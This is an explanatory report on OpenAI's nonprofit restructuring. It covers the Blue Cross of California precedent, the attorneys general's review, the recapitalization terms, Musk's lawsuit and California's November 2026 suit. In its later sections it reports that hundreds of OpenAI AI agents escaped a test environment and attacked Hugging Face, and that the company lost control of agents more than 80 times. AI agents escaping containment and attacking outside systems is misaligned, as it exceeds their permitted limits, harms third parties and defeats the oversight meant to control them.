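The lawyers left the courts to decide whether Musk's early donations had created an enforceable trust. In May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to rule for OpenAI in his lawsuit, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern legal expert on jury ruling in OpenAI's favor* (2026). The verdict was based on when Musk had sued, which a Townhall column called "a technicality", so it did little to clarify what a charity may do with its assets.

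### Blue Cross of California

The petitioners' main precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer founded in 1937. It moved its most profitable operations into a new company, WellPoint, and sold some of the shares to the public in January 1993. The nonprofit kept 80 percent of the company and 97.5 percent of the votes, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. The state's Department of Corporations approved the deal without requiring any payment to charity because Blue Cross remained a nonprofit and controlled the subsidiary.

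Critics called this a loophole. They pointed out that Blue Cross executives also sat on WellPoint's board and could profit from stock options. Blue Cross offered $5 million a year for 20 years, and then agreed with state legislators to give $100 million at once. Gary Mendoza, who took over the department in August 1993, rejected that figure because, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, he considered it far too small given the value the company had built up as a charity.

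In April 1994 Mendoza demanded at least $100 million that year and 40 percent of the nonprofit's WellPoint holdings. Blue Cross replied that no statute entitled him to the shares. One obstacle to a full conversion was that the national Blue Cross association didn't let for-profit companies hold a primary licence to the name. After the association dropped that rule in 1994, Blue Cross proposed to give all its remaining assets to two new foundations and become a for-profit company.

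They still had to agree on a value. Blue Cross wanted to use WellPoint's share price of about $27, but Mendoza insisted on inviting offers to test the market. A competitor, Blue Shield of California, bid $4.5 billion and then $4.8 billion for the whole company, and WellPoint turned down both bids. Consumer Reports found that the two foundations eventually received more than $3.2 billion in cash and shares, 32 times the sum Mendoza had rejected. But 80 percent of Blue Shield's higher bid would have been $3.84 billion, so the charities may have received less than the best available price.

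The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that the California Endowment started with $900 million and the California HealthCare Foundation with $2.1 billion. Both still work on health in California.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that this history "misses the mark" because OpenAI's nonprofit wasn't converting and the health cases relied on a California statute about health facilities. The statute is a real difference, and Mendoza also had leverage because the conversion needed his approval. But according to the company history, California law had no provision requiring a contribution when only the subsidiary was for-profit. Mendoza pressed for one anyway, when Blue Cross was structured much like OpenAI, with a nonprofit controlling a company that had outside shareholders. The case therefore gives some support to the view that keeping control doesn't end a charity's obligations, although it ended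 in a negotiated deal and no court ruled on the question.

The Blue Cross conversion is a weaker guide on whether a charity may give up control. Blue Cross existed to provide affordable medical coverage, and foundations with $3 billion could serve a closely related purpose through grants. Regulators were content to let the foundations lose their power over WellPoint, and the final plan required them to cut their voting share below 5 percent within five years. If Chan Loui is right that overseeing the company was the OpenAI nonprofit's main charitable work, an endowment could not replace that work in the same way.

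Mendoza also wanted the new foundations to be independent of the company that funded them. He approved an earlier merger plan on the condition that the foundations change their board to weaken its ties to WellPoint. By contrast, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the OpenAI Foundation shared all but one of its board members with OpenAI's for-profit company in January 2026.

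## State attorneys general and the October 2025 recapitalization

Unlike a company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for selling assets too cheaply, and the people it exists to help are usually too numerous to act together. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorney general represents them under Delaware law, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

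OpenAI's nonprofit operates in California, where a statute gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which ended the state's review of OpenAI, relies on this statute.

Both attorneys general can demand documents, object to a sale, and ask a court to block it or to restore what the charity has lost. A court can also dissolve a charity and send its assets to another one. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reminded California's attorney general that state law authorises a suit to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. It isn't clear that California could do this to a Delaware corporation, because under the internal affairs doctrine the law of the state of incorporation normally governs how a corporation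 runs itself. The nonprofits that petitioned California in April 2025 argued that the doctrine didn't apply. OpenAI (2025) referred in its lawyers' reply to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability". The review ended in an agreement, so no court had to decide the question.

Donors usually can't sue, because someone who makes an outright gift no longer owns the money. Other members of the public can't sue because everyone shares whatever loss they suffered. These limits protect charities from lawsuits by people who dislike their decisions, but if an attorney general does nothing, often nobody else can act. However, a donor may have attached enforceable conditions to a gift, and a state may let a private person sue in its name. Elon Musk tried both routes. California's attorney general declined to help him in April 2025, but Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit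 against OpenAI* notes that the office remained involved as the state's overseer of nonprofits.

Searches found nothing by Brunson about either attorney general or about whether the nonprofit should keep control. His faculty page at Loyola University Chicago lists among his subjects how the federal income tax "both regulates and fails to regulate tax-exempt organizations", while the attorneys general were applying state charity law.

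### The review

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's plans to restructure. The California attorney general's office wrote to the company on 6 December. According to Johnson, reporting for the news site CalMatters, the office asked about the restructuring plan, the value of the nonprofit's assets and how OpenAI intended to transfer them. The letter cited OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which the assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

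Three weeks later OpenAI announced its plan to separate the business from the nonprofit. Fortune (2024) noted that investors tend to prefer a simpler for-profit structure. According to Bloomberg Law, Jennings also warned in Musk's federal lawsuit that the parties had paid too little attention to the public's interest.

In 2025 OpenAI's critics asked the attorneys general for different things. An April petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website called for California to move the assets to independent nonprofits, as regulators had done with health insurers in the 1990s. In the Not For Private Gain letter, also from April, legal and AI experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees asked for the existing nonprofit to stay in charge. Public Citizen wanted to dissolve the nonprofit, arguing that it had been "little more than a rubber stamp" since at least November 2023. If Public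 Citizen was right, keeping the nonprofit in control would preserve very little independent oversight.

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the business (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" by her and by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Both offices have an interest in taking credit, but their power to challenge the December plan in court gave OpenAI a strong reason to change it.

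In September, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the deal on 10 and 13 October, and the two sides signed the memorandum on 27 October. Both states announced the outcome the next day.

Both states agreed not to object to the recapitalization, but strictly speaking, neither approved it. California's promise depends on the accuracy of the information OpenAI supplied, and its attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none".

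### The terms

The nonprofit's 26 percent stake doesn't appear in the California memorandum or in Delaware's announcement. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The California memorandum records only OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the transaction, but its announcement gives no figures from that work.

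The two states' terms are mostly about control. The nonprofit's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The nonprofit can also remove them, but neither state describes that power as "sole", so other shareholders may be able to remove directors too. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares.

The nonprofit's board may give up the Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in the Class N rights. The notice period doesn't start until the attorney general has all the material facts, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The state can't veto these changes, but the notice period gives it time to go to court.

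The PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. If a new model would bring in $5 billion but has failed a security test, the directors may not count the $5 billion when deciding whether to release it. They may consider profit when setting the price of a safe model, as the directors of any PBC can. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as a safety or security issue, which the memorandum doesn't define.

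The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The PBC must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree.

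Most directors may sit on both the nonprofit's board and the PBC's board, but the agreements gave OpenAI one year to have at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter who did not sit on both.

### Whether the deal preserved the charity

The nonprofit did better in the recapitalization than it would have under the December 2024 plan. It kept the right to choose the company's directors, which it would have lost under that plan, and gained a clear power over safety. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the earlier plan, wrote in November 2025 that the final version contained "substantial improvements".

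The recapitalization left the nonprofit in a weaker position than it had under OpenAI's previous structure. Investors in the capped-profit company had accepted that the mission came before profit in every decision, while the new rule excludes profit only from decisions on safety and security. The recapitalization also removed the profit cap. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", but conceded that the nonprofit now had a large stake it could begin to spend sooner.

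The nonprofit's power over the PBC may also have little effect if the same people run both. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. In a vote to remove the PBC's directors, most of the nonprofit's directors would be deciding on their own removal. Assuming a simple majority decides, the two who sit only on the nonprofit's board would need support from four of the other nine.

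The overlap between the two boards probably matters more for money than for safety. Directors on both boards must put the mission first on safety questions, so their two roles don't conflict there. But the nonprofit and the PBC can have opposing financial interests. If the PBC wanted to buy out the Class N shares, for example, the nonprofit should seek the highest price and the PBC should offer the lowest, and the nine shared directors would owe duties to both.

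Some directors also have outside financial interests. According to the report card, which draws partly on disclosures in Musk's lawsuit, chief executive Sam Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares. A director can lawfully have a stake in a supplier. The critics call this self-dealing, but whether the contract breached any duty depends on whether the two men recused themselves and whether the terms were fair.

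According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta in May 2026 for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the board structure protected them, both before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Bracy also wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share offerings, to get involved.

### The first year under the agreements

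The September update went through 20 commitments one by one and graded OpenAI's compliance using public information:

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N control; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with California; annual training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only decisions on safety; staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent PBC directors |
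| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The first annual report; a second separate director |

The eight "presumed" grades mostly mean that no outsider has seen a breach. For example, neither the contract that sets out the Safety and Security Committee's approval right nor the one on staff and resources is public.

OpenAI has since resolved one of the open items. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board only. According to the report card, this met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline but was the bare minimum.

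The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

The worst failure came two months later, in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain considers the attack foreseeable. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the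 committee about the earlier warnings.

The attack is strong evidence of poor oversight but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the mission-only rule. That rule covers what directors may consider when they decide. Directors who never heard about the problem, or who misjudged it, could have failed badly without putting profit ahead of safety. To prove a breach, the state would need board papers or testimony about the directors' reasons.

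Staffing is a more concrete concern. The committee consists of part-time directors, and as of September there was no public evidence that anyone was employed to help it oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking but still had no chief executive. At Musk's trial, Taylor said the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the PBC was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be less significant than it seems. But it is hard to reconcile with the governing role OpenAI claimed for the nonprofit in its 2023 tax return.

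The report card also says OpenAI removed safety from its mission, whereas the September update found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. The two claims concern different things. The report card refers to a mission statement that it says OpenAI reworded during the restructuring, while the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

### Musk's lawsuit

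Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in August 2024, accusing it of breaking an agreement to operate as a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury found against him because he had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't establish that the recapitalization was lawful. The verdict also doesn't bind California, and the memorandum doesn't affect either side's rights in other litigation.

The Townhall column on the verdict argued that whether OpenAI had honoured its mission was a question of tax law and didn't depend on Musk's right to sue. That is true, but only the IRS can act on that question. Testimony at the trial did give the public information that the state agreements had not, including Kolter's account of the delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit.

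### California's lawsuit of November 2026

When the memorandum was signed, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", according to LAist. On 16 November 2026 he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not charity law, and the introduction describes the alleged wrongdoing without mentioning the memorandum. The suit therefore doesn't appear to rely on the memorandum.

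California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state is asking the court to stop the practices and to make the defendants give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 each for every violation of the unfair competition law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

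These claims are probably easier to prove than a breach of the mission-only rule, because they depend on what OpenAI did and told the public, and the state doesn't have to show that directors were thinking about profit. Some of the allegations could still matter under the memorandum, because OpenAI promised in it to give the attorney general timely information about its operations, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation. Suing the Foundation is awkward for an official whose job includes protecting charitable assets, because the Foundation would pay any penalty out of those assets.

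### No minimum payout

The memorandum doesn't specify how much the Foundation must give away each year. Federal law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets annually, but the rule doesn't apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has been classified as one. In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. A 5 percent rule would have required about $10 billion based on Not For Private Gain's valuation of the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, or about $8.4 billion based on the New York Times figure of $167 billion that Slashdot reposted in December.

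The Foundation has a reason to go slowly, since its wealth is mostly shares in a company that isn't yet publicly traded, and selling a large block quickly could mean accepting a poor price. Not For Private Gain objects to the timing because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. If he is right, grants to prepare society for it would do the most good now.

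Brunson's 2020 article on donor-advised funds dealt with delayed charity in another setting. Donors to these funds get their deduction immediately, but federal law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity. The article is general and was written five years before the recapitalization. The comparison with OpenAI is also limited, because the money in donor-advised funds comes from deductible gifts, whereas most of the Foundation's wealth comes from the rising value of a single company.
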